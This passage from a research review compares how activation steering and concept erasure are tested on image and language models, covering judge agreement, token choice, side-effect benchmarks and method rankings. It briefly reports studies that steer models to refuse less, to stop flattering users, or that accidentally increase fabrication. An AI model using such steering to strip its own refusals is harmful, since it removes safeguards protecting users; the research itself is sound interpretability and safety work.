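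Suppose s = 0.90 and f = 0.05. A reported rate of 42% then corresponds to a true rate of 43.5%, a small difference, but a reported 8% corresponds to a true 3.5%. If f were 0.08, the reported 8% would consist entirely of false alarms. The best erasers in EraseBench score around 8%, so this error could determine their ranking.

The labelled sample has to include edited pictures, because an edit can change how often the scorer is wrong. This is a real danger when the scorer is a vision-language model, as Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) show in *SpurLens*. They asked such models whether a certain object was present in photographs that lacked it. GPT-4o-mini, an older model from OpenAI, wrongly said yes for 3.2% of photographs with misleading cues, such as the object's usual surroundings, and 0.3% of random ones. In another experiment, they deleted the patches of each photograph that contained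 the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50% of the photographs with the most suggestive surroundings and 37% of those with the least suggestive. Photographs with missing patches are unusual inputs, which may inflate both figures, and newer models may do better. But a successful erasure also removes the object and leaves its surroundings, such as ice without the polar bear, so a scorer that relies on surroundings will make the erasure look less complete than it is.

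Human studies don't always measure how often CLIP misjudges what a picture contains. Amara and colleagues had 11 people compare pictures of non-erased concepts from before and after an edit. The participants preferred the quality of the originals, which supports the finding of damage but doesn't show how often CLIP was wrong. In the study by Ko and colleagues, 13 people rated removal from 1 to 5. Those ratings can confirm a ranking, but they can't be used to correct a success rate.

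Hosseini and colleagues checked one of their own tools more thoroughly. They use an object detector to find photographs that contain a misleading cue, then measure how much the cue changes a model's accuracy. People agreed with the detector on 93% of the photographs sampled from one dataset and 89% of those from another. The researchers then replaced the detector's labels with human ones for 20 object-cue pairs and recalculated the effects, which correlated with the originals at 0.988. The second check is more useful to a tester because it shows whether the detector's mistakes change the conclusion.

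### Changing the colour a model reports

Vision-language models can also be the models under test, and no separate judge is needed if the question has a one-word answer. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B misreport colours. Each model turns an image into a sequence of vectors, one per region, and passes them to a language model along with the question.

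The researchers found directions for six colours using drawn shapes on a white background. They got one set of directions from linear probes trained to detect a colour in scenes with several shapes. To get the other set, which they call centroid directions, they averaged the vectors for each colour over pictures of a single shape in many positions, then subtracted the overall average. Centroid directions are closely related to the mean difference.

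To turn colour A into colour B, they changed every image vector h by

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

The edit moves the component of h along the old colour's direction to the new colour's direction, so there is no strength to tune.

The test used 60 natural photographs, ten for each colour. The researchers asked for the colour of the main object in one word, kept the photographs that the model answered correctly, and repeated the question while steering towards each of the other five colours. This allows up to 300 edits per model. The reported percentages fit 295 for Qwen and 275 for InternVL, presumably because those models got a few photographs wrong. An edit succeeded only if the model named the new colour. The table gives success rates in percent. "Simplified probe" keeps only the main axes along which the probe directions vary.

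| Direction | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Simplified probe | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Centroid | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |

The probes had detected colours in new drawn scenes with at least 99.6% accuracy in all three models. In two of them, using the same directions to intervene almost never changed the answer to the intended colour. The gap between detection and intervention that Pahde and colleagues found in image classifiers also appears in these models, which answer in words.

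The comparison isn't entirely fair because the probes were trained on images of crowded scenes and the centroids were computed from images of single shapes, which may explain some of the gap. But simplifying the probe directions helped a great deal without any new images, so the directions were at least part of the problem.

The mean difference isn't always the best steering direction. When Wang and colleagues used it to steer their generator towards the kuvasz, a large white dog, the classifier recognised the breed in 6% of the pictures, against 30% with their own direction. In a simplified model, they show that their direction is proportional to (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹δ, where σ is the noise level. This is the same form as the regularised probe described earlier. They report the comparison with the mean difference for only one breed, and scoring with a classifier may favour a direction that separates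 classes well.

Colour directions from drawn scenes also worked on photographs, even though each drawn colour had a single fixed shade. Shape directions mostly failed on photographs of objects such as square signs, where centroid directions changed the reported shape in 20% of cases for Qwen, 26% for Gemma and 1% for InternVL. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a drawn square is too unlike the square objects in photographs.

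A model may report the new colour even if the edit also changed other things, so a stricter test used drawn scenes with several objects. After an edit from, say, a red square to a blue triangle, the model had to report the blue triangle, stop reporting the red square and still report a third object. Edits using centroid directions passed in 78% of cases for Qwen, 75% for Gemma and 36% for InternVL, while edits using plain probes passed in at most 2%.

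### Directions taken from text

Many vision-language models start as language models that developers later train to process images. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that directions from the original language model can still steer the vision-language model. In a demonstration with one yellow-orange image, the researchers added a text-derived direction for "red" to the image's vectors. As they increased the direction's strength, the model's answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

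They interpret this as a change in what the model sees. It could also be a growing bias towards the word "red", and one question about one colour can't distinguish the two.

Their counting experiment is stronger evidence. They wrote 20 short sentences containing number words, such as "There are three apples", and subtracted the average representation of the other words from that of the number words. Adding the resulting direction raised Idefics3-8B's accuracy on counting questions about CLEVR's drawn scenes from 59.8% to 94.0%. The correct number varies between scenes, so a bias towards one answer couldn't produce this gain. The researchers chose the layer and strength on a different dataset, and used only 50 CLEVR questions to decide which tokens to steer.

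Across the researchers' new datasets, the mean difference raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, sparse autoencoder features by 6.0, probes by 3.9 and the best of 30 written instructions by 1.0. The researchers applied counting directions to counting questions and spatial directions to spatial ones. Swapping the directions would show whether the gains depend on the concept or whether any activation change of the right size helps.

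### Is Waterbirds a fair test for these models?

Hosseini and colleagues doubt that Waterbirds and CelebA are suitable for vision-language models. Waterbirds was designed for classifiers that learn a false link between bird and background from its training images, but vision-language models are tested without training on those images. Its birds are also pasted onto backgrounds and look artificial, which may itself cause a model to fail. Hosseini and colleagues still tested three models, defining "waterbird" in the prompt and asking whether the image contained one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

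| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6 | 81.4 | 96.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 94.3 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 39.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 59.3 | 13.2 | 99.8 | 77.4 |

Every model does worse when the background doesn't match the bird, by 13 to 46 points. Artificial-looking pictures can't easily explain this, because the matching images are pasted together too. A model that can't identify the species may be guessing from the background, but then it is still relying on the background. The objections are good reasons not to use Waterbirds to estimate how often these models fail on ordinary photographs. The dataset still provides a large effect for testing whether an edit reduces reliance on the background.

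The case against CelebA is stronger, because Qwen2-VL recognised blond hair in 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, which leaves almost nothing for an edit to fix. Many of its apparent errors were on faces whose hair colour people also find unclear.

### Asking fixed questions about known scenes

A tester can combine the best parts of these experiments. Take a drawn scene with a red square and a green circle, and a second version in which the square is blue. Apply the red-to-blue edit while the model processes the first scene, then ask the same questions about the edited scene and the unedited second version:

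- What colour is the square?
- Is there a red square?
- What colour is the circle?
- Are the two shapes the same colour?

The second version supplies the correct answers and shows which questions the model gets wrong without any edit. The question about the circle checks for side effects. The tester can also steer the square from red to green to check whether the edit changes the represented colour or only biases the model towards a word. If the represented colour changes, the answer to the last question should become "yes", which a bias towards saying "green" wouldn't produce.

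The tester should decide in advance which answers count. Savietto and colleagues, for example, rejected specific shades such as "lime". Hosseini and colleagues averaged over three wordings of each question to reduce the effect of any one phrasing. The test should also include natural photographs, because the colour directions transferred to them but the shape directions mostly did not.

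## How steering of language models is tested

The fixed questions at the end of the previous section suit concepts such as colour. People also want to steer tone, honesty and subject matter, which appear only in longer replies. The usual test is to let the steered model write freely and have a second language model grade the result. The main example is AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. SWORDBENCH adopts several of AxBench's methods but rejects its scoring method.

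### AxBench step by step

AxBench covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues took them from a list of descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the test runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini answers 72 instructions and works the concept into every answer. These are the positive training examples.
2. The Gemma model answers 72 instructions normally. These are the negatives, and all concepts share them.
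3. Each method computes a direction from the 144 examples.
4. To test detection, the method scores about 72 new passages with known labels. Some are hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.
5. To test steering, the Gemma model answers ten everyday instructions at each of 14 strengths, and a judge model rates the answers.

The positive and negative training examples differ in more than the concept. Different models wrote them, and the negatives mix prose, code and mathematics, while the positives stick to the genre that suits the concept. A mean difference may therefore include some of the difference in style between GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, much as the background direction in Waterbirds included the bird. A later benchmark in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having one model write both answers to the same instruction.

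The judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it expresses the concept (C), how well it addresses the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, and it is 0 if any of them is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, slightly below their ordinary average of 1.67. An answer that is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores 2, 0 and 2. Its ordinary average is 1.33, but its overall score is 0, which is lower than the 1 that a mediocre answer gets for scoring 1 on every scale.

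For each concept, five of the ten instructions are used to choose the strength and the other five to compute the score, so each concept's result is based on five answers. The table gives averages over both models and two layers in each. "Prompting" means that a language model writes a short instruction for the concept, which is placed before the user's instruction. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction to detect the concept and to make the positive answers more likely.

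| Method | Detection AUC | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Whether steered with the mean difference or with probes, at least three quarters of the answers failed completely on at least one of the concept, the instruction and fluency, even at the chosen strength. Such a failure gives an answer a score of zero, and every other answer scores at least 1. The average of 0.239 for the mean difference therefore means that at most 24% of its answers scored above zero. For probes, the limit is 10%.

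Detection performance again predicts steering performance poorly. Probes detect concepts as well as the mean difference does but steer less than half as well. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detects the concept, instead of the one with the matching description, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues caution that the descriptions are often shallow or inaccurate, which may explain part of the autoencoders' poor result.

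High detection scores may not mean much in these tests. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, and Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in generated text.

### How far judges agree with people

Several studies of steering have compared their judges with people. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) had people rate the coherence of 100 outputs from each of four models. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts with one person's. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), three people decided whether steering had made a reasoning strategy, such as backtracking, more explicit. In *MetaSteer* (2026), one postgraduate student scored 50 outputs with the same instructions as the judge.

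| Study | What the judge rated | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | Coherence | Correlation | 0.71–0.94 |
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Concept, relevance and fluency | Accuracy | 0.82–0.95 |
| *Controllable LLM Reasoning* | Reasoning strategy | Accuracy | 0.75–0.85 |
| *MetaSteer* | Steered outputs from two earlier studies | Intraclass correlation | 0.70 |

These figures are much better than the 0.56 that Luo and colleagues found for their judge of factual answers, but the measures differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Some of the samples are also small: the reasoning study had 40 outputs per strategy, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.85 is four outputs. A study with a single annotator can't measure how much people would disagree, which matters because a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

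How well a judge agrees with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't rating at random, since their combined ratings were reliable, but the experts' ratings predicted those ratings no better than the judge's scores did. A judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The study didn't test steering, but there is no apparent reason to expect the choice of raters to matter less for steered text.

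Good overall agreement doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between steering methods. Suppose two methods each succeed in 20% of cases and the judge correctly passes 90% of the successes. If it also passes 10% of the first method's failures, the measured success rate will be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. If it passes 30% of the second method's failures, perhaps because that method makes the model repeat words related to the concept, the measured rate will be 42%. Ranking methods therefore requires agreement figures for each method, but those in the table are broken down by model, task or strategy.

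The wording of the judge's instructions can cause this kind of error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) had to rewrite its instructions for the concept "evil" to include examples of related concepts that shouldn't count. *MetaSteer* also raises the concern that one model often both writes the training examples and grades the results, as in AxBench. A steering method that picked up that model's style might then get credit for the style.

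### Choices made before the judge sees anything

The largest documented swings in results come from how researchers extract the direction. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested 512 concepts in five classes on Llama-3.1-8B. To activate a concept, they began some prompts, but not others, with a sentence such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens: one that opens the label for the next speaker, the word "assistant", one that closes the label, and a line break. Earlier work had taken its vectors from the token that closes the label.

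The table gives the percentage of concepts steered successfully, rounded to whole numbers. Only the token changed, while the data, learning algorithm and evaluation stayed the same.

| Concepts | Opening token | "assistant" | Closing token | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 73 |
| Love of a place | 77 | 7 | 20 | 23 | 78 |
| Personas | 46 | 25 | 63 | 33 | 63 |
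| Experts | 36 | 14 | 55 | 34 | 79 |
| Moods | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Average | 61 | 27 | 49 | 40 | 78 |

A tester who used only the closing token would conclude that about 90% of fears can't be steered, but three quarters of fears can be steered in the same model with the opening token. The opening token is much worse than the closing one for moods, so no single token is best for everything. The method in the last column uses attention, the weights by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. At each layer, it picks the token that attends most to the added sentence. Also changing the training labels and the choice of layers brought the success rate to about 95%.

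A finding that a concept "cannot be steered" therefore often shows only that one extraction procedure failed. The same could be true of a low score in AxBench, even though Wu and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately.

The effect of steering also depends on the prompt. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a model chose between an extraverted and an introverted statement. A direction computed from the average over the input prompt shifted its choices steadily as the steering strength rose, while one computed from the prompt's last token didn't work reliably. When the researchers added a description of a character to the prompt, steering had no effect, and the model answered in line with the description at every strength.

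Steering strength can determine which method performs best. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared ways of choosing which attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) to steer. They tried ten strengths and 12 proportions of heads, from 1% to all of them. In one experiment, which steered Qwen-14B towards writing in verse, their main method succeeded 28% of the time on average across all 120 combinations of strength and proportion, against 17% for randomly chosen heads. But steering every head, which makes the choice of heads irrelevant, succeeded 94% of the time at strength 1, 100% at strength 2 and 4% at strength 5. Their method therefore looks clearly better than random selection if the tester averages over settings, but no better if they pick the best one. The researchers acknowledge that steering all heads gives equivalent control on some models and tasks.

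On the original prompts, steering a random 3% of the heads was enough to make a model fully critical instead of flattering. When the best settings were tested on a separate dataset about flattery, steering succeeded only 10–30% of the time.

### Benchmarks of side effects

AxBench measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, look much more widely. They steer three models to reduce refusals, hallucinations or bias, and then measure behaviour on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. The score for side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on all the datasets outside the target area:

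entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

If steering changes one of four datasets by 20 points and doesn't affect the other three, entanglement is √(400/4) = 10 points, the same as if all four had changed by 10. Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement counts the same as damage. The results for each dataset are therefore more informative than the combined score.

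The largest losses, up to 76%, were in social behaviours such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%. A GPT-4o judge scored the social behaviours, while the reasoning questions had fixed answers, so the scoring could explain some of the difference. But moral and political judgments also changed a lot, even though those tests had fixed choices.

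The low figures for reasoning also depend on a filter. By default, Siu and colleagues reject any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering against refusals and hallucinations became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The unfiltered version would therefore have ranked higher on a benchmark that reported only the success rate.

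Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on the two Gemma models and averaged 11 measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to harmful requests. A-PSR, which learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token, beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. But when they weighted all 11 side effects equally, every representation-editing method that expressed the concept better than prompting also had worse side effects. On the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2 but lowered the 11 measures by an average of 12% of their range.

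Side effects can also grow on new data even when the intended effect stays the same. Yang and colleagues computed directions from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, steering with the mean difference raised the concept score by 0.31 in both English and the other languages. But the loss in relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss in fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58.

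The obvious ways to predict such results from the directions themselves, which would save testers a lot of work, don't work well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between the distance between positive and negative representations and how well steering works. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the side effects. SWORDBENCH's maximum similarity would therefore be a weak substitute for measuring behaviour in these models.

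### Language tests with known attributes

A language test doesn't need a judge if the tester fixes the possible answers. Braun measures how steering changes the difference between the model's scores for two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. He also reports the share of questions on which steering moves this difference the wrong way, which an average wouldn't show.

Steering can also be tested by checking whether a particular word appears in the output. Bhalla and colleagues used ten topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts, and counted an edit as successful if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. This scoring requires no judgment, but it is narrow. It misses a sentence about espresso that doesn't use the word "coffee", and it accepts output that only repeats "yoga". The best editing methods were versions of the logit lens, which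 links directions to words in the model's vocabulary. This may partly reflect the test, because those methods boost the word being counted. Probes detected every topic perfectly on test sentences but needed much larger edits to work.

Five other benchmarks fix more of the test in advance.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, continent or language, without changing the others. For example, the tester transfers part of Tokyo's representation into Paris's. If that part stands for the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. The score averages a method's success at changing the target attribute and its success at preserving the others. The best method on Llama-2-7B was trained directly for both goals.

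*CausalGym*, by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), tests methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as a singular or plural subject, and so require a different next word. Distributed alignment search was the most effective method, outperforming linear probes. It trains a direction in the model's representation so that swapping the values along that direction between the two sentences changes the predicted next word as intended.

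**Opinions in reviews.** In *CEBaB*, by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), people rewrote restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance. Running a classifier on both versions shows how much that aspect affects its rating, and methods for explaining the classifier are tested on how well they estimate this effect. Methods that use internal representations, including INLP, had no clear advantage over simple estimates based on the aspect labels.

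**Occupation and gender.** *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), includes a text counterpart of the Waterbirds test. The tester trains a classifier on biographies in which gender goes with occupation, such as male professors and female nurses. This classifier is less accurate on balanced biographies, and the score is the share of the lost accuracy that the tester recovers by removing the autoencoder features for gender. Across the benchmark, autoencoders that scored better on the usual technical measures didn't reliably do better on practical tests like this one.

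**Steps of a task.** *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), specifies the intermediate values a task should involve, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Replacing that value with one from another question should change the model's answer in a predictable way. Distributed alignment search again located these values best, and autoencoder features did no better than single entries of the representation.

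Methods trained on the effect of an intervention did best in RAVEL, CausalGym and MIB. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, who found that learned interventions usually had better trade-offs than directions computed without training. These results don't prove that such methods find the directions a model normally uses, since training might find an unusual direction that happens to produce the right output.

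### Images or control?

Zaigrajew and colleagues argue for testing on images because a concept in text is spread over many tokens, which makes directions noisy, and because model judges are an imperfect substitute for human ones. SWORDBENCH addresses these problems in four ways, and text tests can use each of them to some extent.

| Part | Text tests that have it | Main difficulty in text |
|---|---|---|
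| Labels for the concept | AxBench's detection test, CEBaB, biographies | Few collections label dozens of attributes in each document |
| Pairs that differ only in the concept | CausalGym, CEBaB | Changing a word or opinion often changes other things |
| One vector per input | Encoders that summarise a whole document | Models that write text compute a vector for every token |
| A fixed classifier | Biographies, multiple-choice questions | It can't score a long reply |

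Pairs of inputs that differ in only one attribute seem to be the hardest feature of image datasets to reproduce in text. Pasting a watermark onto an image leaves everything outside the watermark unchanged. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use prompts that differ in a single word, such as instructions to plant a bomb and instructions to plant a flower, but these differ in subject as well as harmfulness, since one is about gardening. CEBaB's rewritten reviews may vary in style as well as opinion.

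Text can be watermarked too. A tester could copy a set of product reviews, add only the line "Sent from my phone" to each copy, and train a classifier on data in which that line mostly accompanies positive reviews. The tester could then edit one vector per review and calculate steering disparity and collateral damage exactly as SWORDBENCH does. Such a test would share SWORDBENCH's main weakness, because the added line, like the watermark, is very different from a concept such as honesty.

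Using images does not guarantee a single vector to edit. Vision transformers also have many layers and a vector for each patch, and the repairs of Waterbirds classifiers described earlier depended heavily on where researchers intervened. SWORDBENCH avoids this problem by editing only the encoder's final vector. This also avoids what Zaigrajew and colleagues call the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an earlier change. Document encoders can be edited the same way, as in the *LEACE* experiment on biographies. Tests that edit only the final vector, on images or text, provide no evidence about edits made in the middle of a network, where most steering of chatbots takes place.

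Most of the advantage of image tests therefore comes from control, which they too lose once the edited model produces pictures instead of labels, as the previous section showed. Images still have some practical advantages. CelebA has dozens of labels for every photograph, and a drawing program can vary shape, colour and position independently, whereas varying the parts of a sentence that freely would often produce nonsense.

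A more controlled test of a concept such as flattery can miss part of the behaviour. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that a telltale word or phrase can't capture behaviour that is spread over a whole reply, and they leave open whether steering has the same effects on single tokens as on long text. A tester can check this for a particular intervention by running both kinds of test. In the first, the steered model answers multiple-choice questions in which the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with the correct answers fixed in advance. In the second, the same model, steered at the same strength, writes full replies to the same users, and people grade a sample of them. If the multiple-choice score predicts the human grades across several methods and strengths, it can stand in for them when comparing similar interventions. If it doesn't, the multiple-choice test is measuring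 a different behaviour, even though it is better controlled.

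## Which results carry over to language models

Some findings from image tests follow from algebra that holds for any set of vectors, so they also apply to language models. Rankings of methods are less dependable, because they vary with the data and with whether the tester wants to detect a concept, remove it or add it. Generating long answers also raises problems that don't occur in most image tests.

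### Results that follow from algebra

The proof that a good detector can be a poor direction to remove uses only averages and covariances, so it doesn't matter whether the vectors come from photographs or sentences. But it doesn't settle which direction changes a language model's answers most, because that depends on the layers after the edit. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They varied the penalty λ in the regularised probe direction described earlier,

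w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

which approaches the mean difference δ as λ grows. For each λ, they measured how well the direction detects the concept and how much adding it changes the model's answers. A stronger push changes the answers more but also disturbs everything else. They therefore compared all the directions at the same side effect, which they defined as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

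The table gives ranges over the three models. Steering effects are relative to that of the mean difference.

| | Best detector | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detection AUC, both concepts | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
| Steering effect, truthfulness | 0.21–0.64 | 1 |
| Steering effect, sentiment | 0.99–1.11 | 1 |

For both concepts in every model, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. This held in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers per model. Sentiment is a partial exception, since a direction between the mean difference and the best direction for detection steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference. Much of that gain seems to come from a mismatch between the texts used for detection and those used for steering. With matched texts, the gain disappeared in two models and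 shrank in the third.

CLaS-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language, gives similar results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports scores for Llama-3.1-8B on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over 32 languages. The mean difference scored 84.5, a linear probe 48.6, and linear discriminant analysis, which computes Σ⁻¹δ directly, 23.6. Software identifies the language of each answer and a model judges only the answer's relevance, so these differences depend less on a model's judgment than most text results do.

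Steering with the mean difference can fail too. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma-2-2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer on, but steering with the mean difference made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. The researchers think the direction captured differences in how the prompts were built, and that the model's tendency to copy the name into its answer outweighs its signal that the name is unfamiliar. A direction that represents unfamiliarity doesn't necessarily trigger refusal, because the model handles the two in separate steps.

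The other algebraic result is the theorem of He and colleagues on attributes that are correlated with the task. It also holds for any vectors, and the few text results fit it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found a trade-off between removing a concept and keeping the representation useful on every dataset tested. The theorem establishes that a conflict exists, but the accuracy a particular eraser loses on CelebA doesn't predict how much it or another eraser will lose on text. On biographies represented by a DeepSeek model, the eraser of Simai and colleagues reduced gender accuracy to about 57%, close to the 54% that always answering "male" would score. Profession accuracy was still 76%, compared with roughly 50–70% for the eraser of Akbari and colleagues.

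LEACE and SPLINCE are mathematically guaranteed to lead to identical predictions only if someone retrains a linear classifier after the edit. Retraining the last layer of a language model is usually impractical, so the choice of eraser matters more there. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE removed gender stereotypes while preserving related facts in language models they didn't retrain. Two erasers that perform equally well on retrained image classifiers may not do so in a chatbot.

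### Comparing the rankings

SWORDBENCH and AxBench both include the mean difference, a logistic probe, LAT and PCA, but apply them slightly differently. The table ranks the four methods on each task, with 1 as the best. The text results come from Wu and colleagues, and the image results come from Zaigrajew and colleagues. The face results are for DINOv2, and the watermark is "husky".

| Method | Detecting, text | Detecting, faces | Adding, text | Removing watermark, SigLIP | Removing watermark, CLIP | Least collateral damage, faces |
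|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Logistic probe | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| LAT | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PCA | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Across the benchmarks, the mean difference and the probe detect concepts much better than LAT and PCA do, and the gap between the top two on text is only 0.002. The mean difference beats the probe at changing the output, whether by adding a concept to text or by removing a watermark. CLaS-Bench also ranks the mean difference above the probe for this purpose, so of all the rankings here, this one has the best support for carrying over.

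LAT's success with watermarks depended on exact pairs and doesn't carry over to language models. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues pair text examples at random, and LAT's steering score was about half that of the mean difference. We can't tell from AxBench whether the probe's low collateral damage on faces carries over, because each text isn't labeled with dozens of overlapping attributes.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to compare because AxBench steers with a single feature, while most of the SWORDBENCH versions combine many. The closest match is the mean difference passed through an autoencoder. On images, using the autoencoder mostly didn't help, and in CLaS-Bench it scored 42.3, half the score of the plain mean difference. But the two CLaS-Bench directions came from different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only cause of the drop. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's low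 ranking of autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines.

Some of the disagreement in the table arises because detecting, removing and adding a concept require different properties of a direction. In the earlier example with two numbers, the probe direction detected the concept well, but projecting it out left most of the concept's shift δ in place. A push of length 1 along the probe direction moves the representation 0.77 along δ and 0.64 sideways. If later layers ignore the sideways part, a slightly stronger push makes up for the imperfect direction. If they respond to it, the push has side effects and the tester has to use a weaker one. Sadeghi and Becker could predict where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept by assuming that only the part of the push along δ changes the behaviour.

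Adding a concept can also work better or worse than removing it within the same model. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), steering the Dolphin model towards empathy succeeded 94% of the time, but steering it away made its output break down. A watermark test only involves removal, so it couldn't have predicted the success of steering towards empathy.

### Running one method on both images and text

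*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) is one of two studies that allow a more direct comparison than separate benchmarks do, because it tests the same method on images and text. The method finds the directions for the task and for a misleading cue together, and requires them to be perpendicular. It then deletes the cue's directions and trains a new linear classifier. Holstege and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier erasers on the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA and on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. It therefore ranked first on both images and text, though its inventors ran the comparison. All three tests also end with a retrained classifier, so the text test resembles the image tests far more than it resembles steering a chatbot.

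Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that write text and draw pictures with the same weights. They computed mean differences for eight concepts, such as happy or sad, from 100 pairs of short sentences and from 100 pairs of edited pictures. They then added the directions from text while the model drew pictures, and the directions from pictures while it wrote text. In one model, UniAR, directions from text had 84% of the effect on pictures that directions from pictures had, and directions from pictures had 74% of the effect on text that directions from text had.

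The average combines very different results for different concepts. Emotion directions worked well both from text to pictures and from pictures to text. Size directions from text worked on pictures, but those from pictures had only 32% of the normal effect on text, averaged over the three models. Directions for left and right mostly failed. In the other two models, directions from text often steered pictures better than directions from pictures did. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak picture directions, which raise the ratio for any direction compared with them. A model judged all the outputs, and its judgments agreed moderately with people's. The study supports using the mean difference on both images and text for broad concepts such as emotion, but it tested no other method, so it can't show that a ranking of methods carries over.

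Transferring a direction from one model to another is harder. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the representations of their three language models, then used the maps to transfer the directions. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance detection. The transferred mean differences had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own direction, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. Some of the loss may come from the maps, but if steering results transfer less reliably than detection results between language models, a tester has little reason to expect better between an image encoder and a language model.

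### Tokens, layers and the Hydra effect

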